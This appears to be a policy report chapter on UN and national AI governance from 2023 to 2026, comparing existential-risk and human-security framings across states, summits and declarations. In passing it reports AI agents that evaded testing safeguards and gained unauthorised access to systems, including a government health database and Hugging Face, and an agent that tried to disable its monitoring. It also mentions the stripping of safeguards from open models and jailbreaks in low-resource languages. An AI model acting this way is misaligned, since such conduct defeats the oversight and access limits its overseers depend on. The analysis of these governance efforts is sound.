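In an early reference to extinction at the General Assembly, Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told delegates in September 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden recount in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Researchers and executives had signed the same sentence that May, so Dowden was passing on their warning more than making a British forecast.

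Ministers then used milder language. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which removed some everyday harms from its remit. That September David Lammy, by then deputy prime minister, told the Security Council that the world was about to be "flooded with super-powerful AI". According to the United Nations summary of the debate, his answer was "resilience", which means preparing people for a shock rather than preventing it.

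Prime Minister Andy Burnham brought back the stronger warning in 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that people could neither fully understand nor be sure of controlling. He proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would negotiate during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

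- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors.

The first guardrail is about loss of control, and the last is broad enough to cover almost anything. In the same announcement, Burnham said the speed of a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. If an attack stops someone's benefit payments, that person has a human security problem regardless of what happens with self-improving AI. Burnham treated both this kind of harm and self-improving AI as reasons for the same programme of testing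 and defence.

The compact is still a proposal, and the choice of forum matters. The G20 includes the United States and China, and an agreement on frontier AI would achieve little without them. But most UN members have no seat of their own there. The European Union and the African Union represent many of these countries, but Pacific and Caribbean island states are not represented.

### The United States

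The United States led the General Assembly's first AI resolution in March 2024. Eighteen months later, under President Donald Trump, its representative told the Security Council that the country rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the statement came the day before the UN launched the Global Dialogue.

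American officials have repeated the position since. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI", and objected to "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Trump had attacked the idea as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were travelling to the UN to ask for oversight. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", which Gold argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) set him apart even from China's leader.

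The United States opposes global governance of AI but is open to some international cooperation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues and said that American officials were already talking to allies about responses to certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). By the autumn the United States also had what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. Kratsios did not rule out dialogue when he told the Security Council in September that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

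American objections are mainly about who would hold authority over AI, but they affect proposals on both existential risk and human security. They would rule out an agency that could inspect frontier models and a UN body with power over discrimination or surveillance. They would not rule out sharing incident reports with selected governments.

### China

President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The initiative centred on development, national sovereignty and a larger voice for poorer countries, and opposed obstacles that keep other countries from developing AI. It also called for AI to stay under human control at all times and supported discussions at the UN on an international institution. The Chinese position therefore included both of the UN's main framings from the beginning, but put development ahead of them.

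Chinese diplomats have mostly emphasised development since then. Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, asked the Security Council in September 2025 for a consensus on governance that would guide AI towards inclusiveness. A year later The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) said China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN. Supporting UN oversight commits China to less than it might seem to, because China could veto any binding decision by the Security Council.

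Language on AI risk inside China became much stronger in November 2026. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Chinese officials read Qiushi for signals of what the leadership considers acceptable to say, though the essay is not a negotiating position. If Chinese diplomats adopted this language at the UN, warnings about "loss of control" would no longer come mainly from invited scientists and Western governments.

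### The Group of 77, African states and small islands

The Group of 77 is a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that usually negotiates on economic questions together with China. At a September 2023 summit in Havana on science and technology, its leaders adopted a declaration that rejected technological monopolies. Because its positions have to be acceptable to countries as different as Brazil, Chad and Singapore, the group can agree on access to technology more easily than on a forecast about superintelligence.

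Individual governments' positions vary more. At the Security Council's debate in September 2025, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, said that Africa had suffered after every critical invention, citing the technology that held enslaved Africans in bondage and the gunpowder that killed so many in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. He called the subject "quite visceral" for Africans. He proposed a global framework to limit the harm that a few countries and private companies could do with such power. This fear of domination fits neither the development framing nor a list of everyday harms.

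Small island states have taken a common position on climate change for decades but do not yet seem to have one on AI. In the same debate, Fiji's prime minister, Sitiveni Rabuka, noted how much people now rely on digital technology and said that AI could not settle conflicts by itself, because peace is "ultimately a human process". Guyana, which is on the mainland but belongs to the UN's group of small island developing states, expressed concern about the gap between rich and poor countries. Barbados later co-hosted a UN summit on AI safety in November 2026.

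### Japan and the Holy See

Japan has done more for human security than any other state, but much of its AI diplomacy has focused on frontier models. It has promoted human security at the UN since the late 1990s and was a main sponsor of the Assembly's 2012 resolution on it. Its main AI initiative is the Hiroshima process, which it started during its G7 presidency in 2023 and which produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. In November 2026 Japan also signed the Paris Call, which does not mention human security. Japanese officials do talk about "human-centric" AI, which expresses part of the same idea.

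The Holy See is a permanent observer at the UN, so it can speak but not vote. Pope Francis asked for a binding treaty on AI in his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024. *Antiqua et nova*, a doctrinal note the Vatican published a year later, discusses bias, work and loneliness, and also says that the possibility of AI threatening humanity's survival deserves serious attention.

His successor, Leo XIV, devoted an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI in May 2026. He argued that making AI more moral will not be enough if only a handful of people decide what counts as moral, and he called for politics "capable of slowing things down". The General Assembly's resolutions never consider slowing down. The pope's reason for it concerns power as well as danger, and on power his view is fairly close to that of Sierra Leone's foreign minister.

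### How African governments write and speak about AI

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on any one region. It covers 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African states and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, as well as 14 strategy documents from 13 countries and the African Union.

The researchers read each document in full and coded it by hand. They rated each strategy on its tone (enthusiastic, instrumental or cautious), its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and risk, and the detail of its institutional plans. They sorted the speeches into three groups. "Development champions" present AI as a source of growth and say little about risk, "governance advocates" stress ethics and regulation, and "strategic balancers" combine strong ambitions for growth with a real discussion of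 risk.

They also divided safety risks into "proximate" ones, which existing systems already pose, and "structural" ones, which may grow as AI becomes more capable. The proximate risks are disinformation, biased software, surveillance and cybercrime, and most of these are human security concerns. The structural risks are power concentrated in a few states or companies, weaker democratic accountability, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. This category overlaps only partly with existential risk, because it also includes dependence on foreign technology.

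All 14 strategies got the top rating for emphasis on development. Nigeria connects AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be Africa's AI hub. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed this attitude in 2026 when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

Ratings for safety vary far more. The table covers the ten parties (nine countries and the African Union) for which Iluobe and Selvan rated both strategies and speeches.

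| | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches | Type of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
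| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Zambia | Low | Low | Development champion |

Four governments paid less attention to safety in their speeches than in their strategies, and only South Africa paid more. Officials and consultants write strategies, often with international templates for reference, while leaders give speeches to investors and voters. The speeches are probably the better guide to what a government will say at the UN.

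Iluobe and Selvan found that when governments did discuss risk, they were overwhelmingly concerned with immediate harms such as disinformation, loss of privacy, bias, cyberattacks and lost jobs. These harms are real. Altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tension during Kenya's 2022 election, and OpenAI has reported attempts to use its tools to influence a presidential election in Ghana.

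The study has several weaknesses. Iluobe and Selvan included only statements with AI as their central subject, and left out some material because of language and translation problems. They covered countries with an AI strategy, which most African states lack, so their sample consists of the most engaged governments. They don't report checking whether a second reader would give the same ratings. Some ratings also seem inconsistent with their text, which lists Ethiopia among the countries focused on adoption although its strategy scored higher on safety than South Africa's.

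A bigger problem with the finding about near-term risk is that the published ratings, which run from low to high, do not separate proximate from structural safety, so readers cannot use them to check how much of each a document contains. Some classifications are also debatable. Kenya's strategy warns of "data colonialism" and the power of platforms, which sound like structural risks under the study's definition. Kabba's speech on the power of a few countries and companies would surely count as structural, but Sierra Leone was not in the sample. African governments may therefore be more worried about concentrated power than the study suggests. The finding that they say almost nothing about AI systems escaping control looks firmer.

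One of the competing explanations for the pattern is that a government short of clinics and electricity may reasonably treat AI safety as a luxury. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has said that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while people lack power. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this, but object that disinformation and surveillance already hurt Africans, so governments cannot sensibly postpone dealing with them. They also suspect outside influence, citing research on how large technology companies shape governments' priorities. They add that near-term harms have identifiable victims and fit existing laws, which makes them easier for a ministry to handle.

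Their material contains nothing on lobbying or budgets, so it cannot show which of these explanations is right. The ratings are weak evidence that scarcity is not the whole explanation. Rwanda and Ethiopia are much poorer than Egypt, yet their strategies received medium-high ratings for safety and Egypt's received a low one. But 14 documents are too few to settle the question, and a poor country can adopt a well-drafted strategy without being able to carry it out.

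Iluobe and Selvan want African governments to pay more attention to structural risk, and they thank participants at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which has done much to promote work on existential risk. Their sympathies are a reason for someone with different priorities to repeat the coding, though they do not invalidate it.

### The call by Norway and Finland

On 21 September 2026, as leaders were arriving in New York, Norway's prime minister and Finland's president published a joint statement that other leaders could sign. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the text and the first signatures, from leaders of 20 states and the European Commission. By 25 September, 26 states had signed, but not the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026, in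 Turkish). By 20 November, the number of states had risen to 32.

The signatories began by citing recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Two days after publication, Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister and a signatory, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained such access to a government database of health statistics.

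The signatories made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has scientific expertise and access to trusted evaluation.
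- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

The last request revives the idea of an agency, which the Advisory Body had set aside in 2024 because its members thought states had little interest in one. Two years later, 32 governments had agreed to "explore" it, but that word commits them to very little, and nobody specified the thresholds.

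The statement is about control, but it does not use the words "existential", "extinction" or "catastrophic". Its call for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI" is a concession to the development framing. The leaders of Kenya and South Africa were among the initial signatories. Iluobe and Selvan had classed both countries as governance advocates, and these signatures are limited evidence for that classification.

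Britain, France and Japan were not among the first signatories. All three signed the Paris Call seven weeks later, and Burnham announced his own G20 plan the day after the Norwegian and Finnish statement appeared. A country's absence from the first signatories may therefore reflect a competing plan or a ministry's delay more than disagreement.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron's initiative differs from the Norwegian and Finnish one mainly in that companies also signed it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories of 9 November as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four research and civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on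 AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Gill counted 17 states on 20 November. Neither published list included the United States, China, Google or Meta.

The signatories committed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, accept responsibility according to their role, and share information about serious incidents. They explicitly named cyberattacks, the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "loss of control". No General Assembly resolution on civilian AI has used that last phrase, but this smaller group of nine governments and several leading developers agreed on it.

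Developers promised mechanisms to shut down the models they operate, including during training and internal use. Covering those stages matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested when they escaped. Developers also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", which means removing the safeguards from a model whose files anyone can download. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

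One clause is useful for human security because people harmed by foreign software now have little recourse. The policymakers who signed the text recognised that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders", both to protect those affected and to give companies legal certainty. Everyday harms are otherwise almost absent from the text, with no mention of discrimination, children, jobs or human rights.

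*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint by the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks means of enforcement. The wording supports the complaint. The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties, developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and the parties agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism on incident reporting would help. The official Canadian copy calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy add "verification", which was probably a late request. A commitment to verify is stronger than one to report, but the text does not assign the work to a new body.

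### Is the split simply rich against poor?

A common account of AI diplomacy is that rich states worry about extinction while poor ones worry about being left behind. Some evidence supports this. By the World Bank's income groups for 2025, 15 of the 20 states that first signed the Norwegian and Finnish statement were high-income countries, as were eight of the first nine to sign the Paris Call. About a third of all UN members are in that group. Every strategy in the African study put development first.

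There are major exceptions to the pattern of rich governments emphasizing existential risk and poor ones emphasizing present harms. The United States, the richest large country, has dismissed existential risk at the Security Council, while Sierra Leone, one of the poorest countries, signed a text that mentions loss of control. Rich governments also spend much of their time on present harms. At their 2026 summit in France, leaders of the advanced economies agreed on child safety commitments, including joint measures against AI-generated abuse images, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Russia, which is not a poor country, told the Security Council in 2025 that AI might displace workers and widen the gap between advanced and developing economies.

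The rich-against-poor account also combines two questions that governments answer separately: which harms to stress, and how much authority any international body should have.

| | Harms stressed | International authority |
|---|---|---|
| Norway and Finland | AI that escapes testing and control | Common standards, perhaps a new institution |
| United Kingdom | Loss of control, cyberattacks | Shared guardrails, negotiated in the G20 |
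| United States | Overregulation; some security threats | None over AI; limited cooperation on incidents |
| China | Exclusion, and lately loss of control | Oversight within the UN |
| Sierra Leone | Power held by a few states and companies | A global framework |
| Holy See | Threats to dignity, concentrated power | A binding treaty |

A country's income does little to predict whether it supports more international authority over AI. Sierra Leone and Norway both want more international rules, while the main opponent, the United States, is rich. Whether a country is home to leading AI companies seems to matter more, because inspections and limits would fall first on those companies. That would help to explain why the United States resists and why China, which supports UN oversight in general, signed neither declaration. It does not explain why France and Britain, which also have important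 AI developers, are asking for common rules. But both are far behind the United States and China, and a country that is behind has more to gain from rules that bind everyone.

Income does affect a government's ability to act on its position. The Norwegian and Finnish statement relies on qualified evaluators, and the Paris Call relies on testing institutes that publish comparable results. Iluobe and Selvan note that only one African country belongs to the international network of such institutes. Sierra Leone's health ministry, for example, might share Norway's fear of uncontrolled AI but have nobody who could test a model before a hospital starts using it.

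## How the 2026 Geneva and Bridgetown meetings tried to join the two framings

Governments that fear uncontrollable AI and governments that fear being left without AI met twice under UN auspices in 2026, at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July and at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November. Speakers at both meetings argued that the two worries call for much of the same work, because a country that cannot test or understand AI systems cannot protect its people from either harm.

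### How the Geneva Dialogue divided its time

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July. Tammsaar told the closing session that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states had registered. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives lower figures, just over 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations, probably because some people who registered did not attend.

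The organisers merged the Assembly's seven themes into four sessions. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) shows how long each one had:

- opportunities and implications of AI, two hours on Monday;
- capacity-building, access and digital foundations, two hours at the same time;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, three hours on Tuesday;
- human rights, transparency and human oversight, three hours at the same time.

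Safety therefore had as much time as human rights and more than capacity-building. But the plenary sessions, where ministers spoke, were titled "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all", a phrase from the development framing. A delegate who stayed from beginning to end had nearly fifteen scheduled hours, at most three of them on safety. A delegation with only one AI expert had to choose between safety and human rights, which made it harder to connect the two.

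Guterres tried to connect the two framings at the opening. In the official text of his remarks, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he described an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent". According to a UN account, he wanted any future agreement to put safety first, especially children's safety, and to guarantee developing countries access to the technology.

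### The session on safe AI

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's minister for science and technology, led the safety session with Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI. The organisers had combined safety with interoperability, meaning here that countries with different rules can still use each other's tests, reports and definitions. A facilitator compared interoperability to travel adapters, which let a laptop work abroad without every country changing its plugs.

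Much of the discussion was about those adapters. Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys said his firm had tried and failed to use AI to match one set of rules to another. He found that even "transparency" had different meanings, referring to a model people could explain in one set of standards and to adequate logs and evidence in European law. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, warned that developers may move to countries with weak oversight if rules remain fragmented.

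Bogantes made the clearest connection to inequality. "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence", she said, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*. The countries and companies with the most computing power influence which risks researchers measure, in which languages, and whose certificates others accept. She proposed achieving "minimal viable interoperability" before the next Dialogue, with shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages.

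One speaker, presenting a report on AI risks, said that weak risk management could lead to "very serious and, yes, even catastrophic harms" as capabilities improve. But neither Bogantes nor Finlay mentioned catastrophe or loss of control when they summed up. Their closing points covered shared baselines, independent testing, human oversight and languages. The omission may reflect the session's subject, which was compatible rules, more than the participants' views.

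Speakers in the capacity-building session also discussed testing, but started from the needs of developing countries. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* quotes Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in Goa, as calling the lack of oversight capacity "one of the least-discussed AI divides". It also lists evaluations, procurement standards and incident reporting among the things developing countries need help with. Frontier safety researchers ask for most of these too.

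### What the co-chairs recorded, and what the session leaders wanted

López and Tammsaar did not have to negotiate their summary with governments. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published by the UN's technology office, gives the four areas where they saw views converging:

1. AI holds promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build "capacity, not access alone";
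2. divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them takes sustained investment;
3. human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system;
4. nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place for governments and others to cooperate.

The first and second of the four are mostly about development, and the third combines human rights with human security. None is about catastrophic risk or keeping control of frontier AI. The four also leave out a pathway towards an AI governance agency, which at least one speaker in Geneva had asked for, according to a participant's notes in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 1*.

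Five civil society coalitions had asked for more in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They wanted the summary to make a precautionary approach the baseline and to list uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, with examples ranging from mass biometric surveillance to AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. That list joined the two framings by treating both as grounds for prohibition, whereas the co-chairs' four points join them mainly through capacity.

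In September, two months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, Bogantes and Finlay went further in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) than they had in their closing remarks. They wrote that developers should publish their safety protocols and release new systems only after independent tests against agreed capability thresholds. They also called for incidents to be monitored and reported after release.

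They then proposed steps that the UN could take at once:

- a formal channel for the Scientific Panel's evidence to reach the Dialogue before it meets again in May 2027;
- a common safety baseline, grounded in human rights law and built from existing codes and technical standards;
- a trust fund so that poorer governments, researchers and civil society groups can attend;
- a few cross-border "sandboxes", where regulators from several countries supervise tests of the same product.

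The steps for the UN do not include testing before release, the demand that would do most to address loss of control. Bogantes and Finlay acknowledged the constraints of working at the UN, and their list seems to reflect them, since the UN can fund a delegate's travel much more easily than it can delay a company's product launch.

### The Bridgetown summit

Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados and Guterres hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. The UN expected about 150 participants, some of them online, but Xinhua reported that more than 250 took part, from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society. One roundtable covered access, inclusion and languages. The organisers left out military uses, as in Geneva, and planned no negotiated outcome.

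At the close, Guterres called on states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report, lists six elements:

- safety measures that countries hold in common;
- similar methods of testing;
- explicit standards and safeguards;
- minimum rules on transparency;
- outside assessment and supervision of the most advanced models;
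- help for countries that could not otherwise carry out the rest.

The last element connects the framework to human security and development, while the rest of the list could have come from a meeting of frontier safety institutes. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Guterres wanted states to develop the framework within a year. According to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), he wanted international oversight to ensure that humanity keeps control of the technology.

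Three days earlier, Gill had described something milder, a framework that countries could use to build their own safety infrastructure. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", he said in remarks that Global Issues carried. The United States, which rejects global governance of AI, can tolerate this more easily. But if the framework is not regulation, a developer could refuse independent evaluation, and the UN could do nothing about it.

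Voluntary rules can still become effective if someone else enforces them. A health ministry could refuse to buy a model that had not passed the framework's tests, or a national parliament could copy the tests into law. President Emmanuel Macron made a similar argument in a video message to the summit, saying that developers should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call to enter markets. This would work better for France, which belongs to a large common market, than for Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people.

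The timing is also awkward because Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework for eleven of the twelve months. The Dialogue's second meeting, in May 2027, is an obvious place to work on it, but delegates there can agree only on "common understandings". A Secretary-General's request is not a mandate, and if the Assembly considers giving one, it may well bargain over the six elements as it did over the Panel.

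### The Bridgetown Call to Action

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua, the call asks governments, businesses, lenders and foundations to put more money into AI capacity in the global South. Requesting money for capacity under a title about safety either joins the two aims or replaces safety with capacity.

Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and stronger institutions to manage AI risks, particularly in the global South. They had also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power.

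Accounts of the summit emphasise different things. Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, might be expected to lead with investment. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's transport and communications ministry took the main message to be human-centric, well-governed AI with more evenly shared benefits. The ministry's minister said the summit had heeded the call by Finland and Norway for control of frontier AI. Participants could evidently take either framing from the summit, which is convenient for diplomacy but gives a budget officer little guidance on what to fund first.

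### Does protection depend on being able to test?

Mottley argued in Bridgetown that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its own people. Her argument can be put in four steps:

1. A few countries develop the leading AI systems, but people use them, and can be harmed by them, almost everywhere.
2. Whether a system is safe depends partly on local conditions, such as the language its users speak and the networks it connects to.
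3. Developers rarely test for most of those conditions, so a problem may go unnoticed unless someone tests locally.
4. A country without testers, regulators and incident responders therefore relies on foreign companies to protect it, whatever the danger is.

For everyday harms this seems right. A clinic cannot learn from an English-language test whether a model translates dosage instructions correctly into a Caribbean creole. The ability to respond is also very uneven. Gill, citing the World Bank, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. There are more than three times as many high-income countries as low-income ones, which explains only a small part of the difference.

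The argument is weaker for loss of control. Barbados could have excellent testers and still be unable to stop an agent that escapes from a laboratory in another country, because preventing that depends on the developer and the government with authority over it. Local capacity is not enough to protect a small state, but it can help the state limit the damage, notice warning signs that others miss, and argue knowledgeably for rules that bind the developer.

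An interviewer at the summit asked Mottley whether a frontier laboratory should pay if its AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and whether Barbados should have a "kill switch" to block the laboratory's models during a crisis. She said yes to both and told the audience that the power to stop "has to be a condition of the sale".

Payment would help the bank's customers and give laboratories a reason to be careful. The switch would help if Barbados had bought the model and it started to misbehave in a tax office. It would do much less against the agent in the question, because that agent might have no customers in Barbados, and cutting off Barbadian customers does not stop a model from running elsewhere. A government that depended on the model for hospitals and payments might also hesitate to use the switch.

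Rich states also depend on testing in poor ones. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying that "safety travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. If many countries cannot do these things, everyone, including developers, loses information about how models fail. This gives rich states a selfish reason to pay for testing in poor ones, and it is probably the part of the argument most likely to persuade them.

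### Which remedies serve both aims

The proposals from Geneva and Bridgetown differ a good deal in how far they serve both human security and the prevention of catastrophe.

| Remedy | Everyday harms | Loss of control and other catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Yes, if evaluators test local uses | Yes, if they see models before release |
| Sharing incidents and near misses | Yes | Yes |
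| Testing in local languages | Yes, its main purpose | Partly, by finding holes in safeguards |
| Shared computing power | Yes, through local research and services | Only the share used for testing |
| Power to cut off a supplier | Yes, for systems a country has bought | Very little |
| Thresholds for release | Somewhat | Yes, their main purpose |

Incident sharing is arguably the measure that best serves both framings. If a hospital reports that a model invented a test result, other hospitals can check theirs, and if a laboratory reports that an agent tried to switch off its monitoring, other laboratories can look for the same behaviour. Guterres included near misses, which matter most for catastrophes because there is no long record of catastrophes to learn from. But the reports have to go to different people, since a national health regulator could do little with the laboratory's report,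 and somebody has to decide which reports are urgent. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* describes an earlier proposal for an international incident-response centre, which would go beyond sharing reports.

Independent evaluation serves both aims only if there is money for two kinds of work. Testing a finished product in a rural clinic takes patients, nurses and translators, and a country can start without anyone's permission. Testing whether an unreleased model can deceive its overseers takes rare technical skills and privileged access, which requires the developer's cooperation.

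Testing models in local languages is a human security measure that can also protect people in other countries. The Scientific Panel's brief on capacity-building, published the day before the summit, recommends such testing as a way for countries to find where models "fall short or are unsafe". A model that refuses in English to help make a pathogen may be more willing in a language with little training data, and someone in any country can type the request in that language. Testers in Bridgetown or Addis Ababa may therefore find a flaw that endangers people in London.

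Shared computing power is the remedy least related to existential risk. A regional pool of chips would mainly let universities and small companies build and run AI. Its managers could reserve time for safety tests, but no such rule appears in the reports from Bridgetown.

### Is this safety, or development aid under another name?

People worried about frontier AI could object that "safety" is becoming a label for whatever poorer countries already needed. There is some evidence for this. The Bridgetown Call reportedly seeks investment in AI capacity, with no indication of how much should go to safety. The Elders, a group of former leaders, argue in *Governments must act now* that AI safety "must be broadened" to include social, political and economic impact. The civil society coalitions in Geneva wanted gender treated as a structural part of safety, and described sexualised deepfakes as safety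 failures in their own right.

A woman whose face appears in such a deepfake has good reason to call it a safety failure. But a broad definition of AI safety can hide gaps in funding. If it covers both a course on writing prompts and a laboratory for testing agents, a donor can pay for the course and report progress on safety while nobody pays for the laboratory.

One reply came from UN country coordinators, who asked the Geneva safety session to build "the capacity to govern AI, not simply to use it". They meant regulators, judges and civil servants who can oversee AI systems. This distinction can be applied to a grant by asking whether it pays for people who use AI or people who check it. The UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* reports that officials at the Dialogue announced 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, with AI tools and research products far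 outnumbering training. The published totals do not yet separate learning to use AI from learning to test it.

Another reply is political. Developing countries hold most of the Assembly's votes, and their governments have little reason to work on frontier controls that offer them nothing. A majority may require putting capacity in the same package. I expect that to help with a resolution, but it helps less with the country that hosts most of the leading developers, because a majority in the Assembly can't replace that country's consent.

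### Could wider access spread dangerous capabilities?

The opposite objection is that successful capacity-building may increase risk, because the chips, open models and skills that help a university detect crop disease can also help someone attack a power grid. In Geneva, the head of Current AI, a public-private partnership, announced a chatbot built entirely from open components from several countries. Nobody can switch off or recall a model once people have downloaded its files, so a project that frees countries from foreign suppliers also weakens one means of control.

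Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, expressed both concerns in Bridgetown, saying that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but that its spread, especially in the global South, needed to speed up. Developers could do both by slowing work on the most dangerous new capabilities while spreading tested tools, but the two aims conflict when the same model has those capabilities and is also the tool being spread, as is increasingly the case with general-purpose models.

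Supporters of access can reply that a regional computing pool would be far too small to train a frontier model. This addresses the fear of new frontier developers but not the fear of misuse, because removing the safeguards from an existing open model takes much less computing power than training one. A better reply is that anyone with a modest budget can already rent enough chips to remove safeguards, so a public pool that checks its users would add little danger. Attackers could also still target countries left without defenders.

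The risk that access adds depends on what people get access to. Training incident responders adds almost none. A supervised service that runs a tested model adds some, but the provider can cut off a user who abuses it. Releasing the files of a very capable model adds the most, because no one can reverse the release. The reported proposals from Bridgetown group all of these under capacity. A risk framework that separated them would answer much of the objection.

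## Which AI harms have a UN body responsible for them

The risk framework that Guterres requested in Bridgetown would need an office to run it, and the UN has none for frontier AI. The UN is much better equipped to deal with some other AI harms. For example, using AI to turn a child's photograph into abuse material comes under a treaty, a committee that questions governments about it, and an agency that works in more than 190 countries and territories.

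A mandate does not by itself oblige governments to report to a UN body or allow that body to stop anyone.

### AI-generated child sexual abuse material

The main treaty is the Optional Protocol on the sale and sexual exploitation of children, which the General Assembly adopted in 2000. States that join must criminalize producing, distributing or selling sexual images of children. They also report to the Committee on the Rights of the Child, a body of 18 independent experts that replies with recommendations but cannot impose penalties. The United States joined the protocol, although it never ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

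The protocol covers any representation of a child "by whatever means", so it applies to a deepfake made from a real child's photograph. Its coverage of images of children who do not exist is less certain. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *Guidelines regarding the implementation of the Optional Protocol* (2019) only "encourages" governments to outlaw such images.

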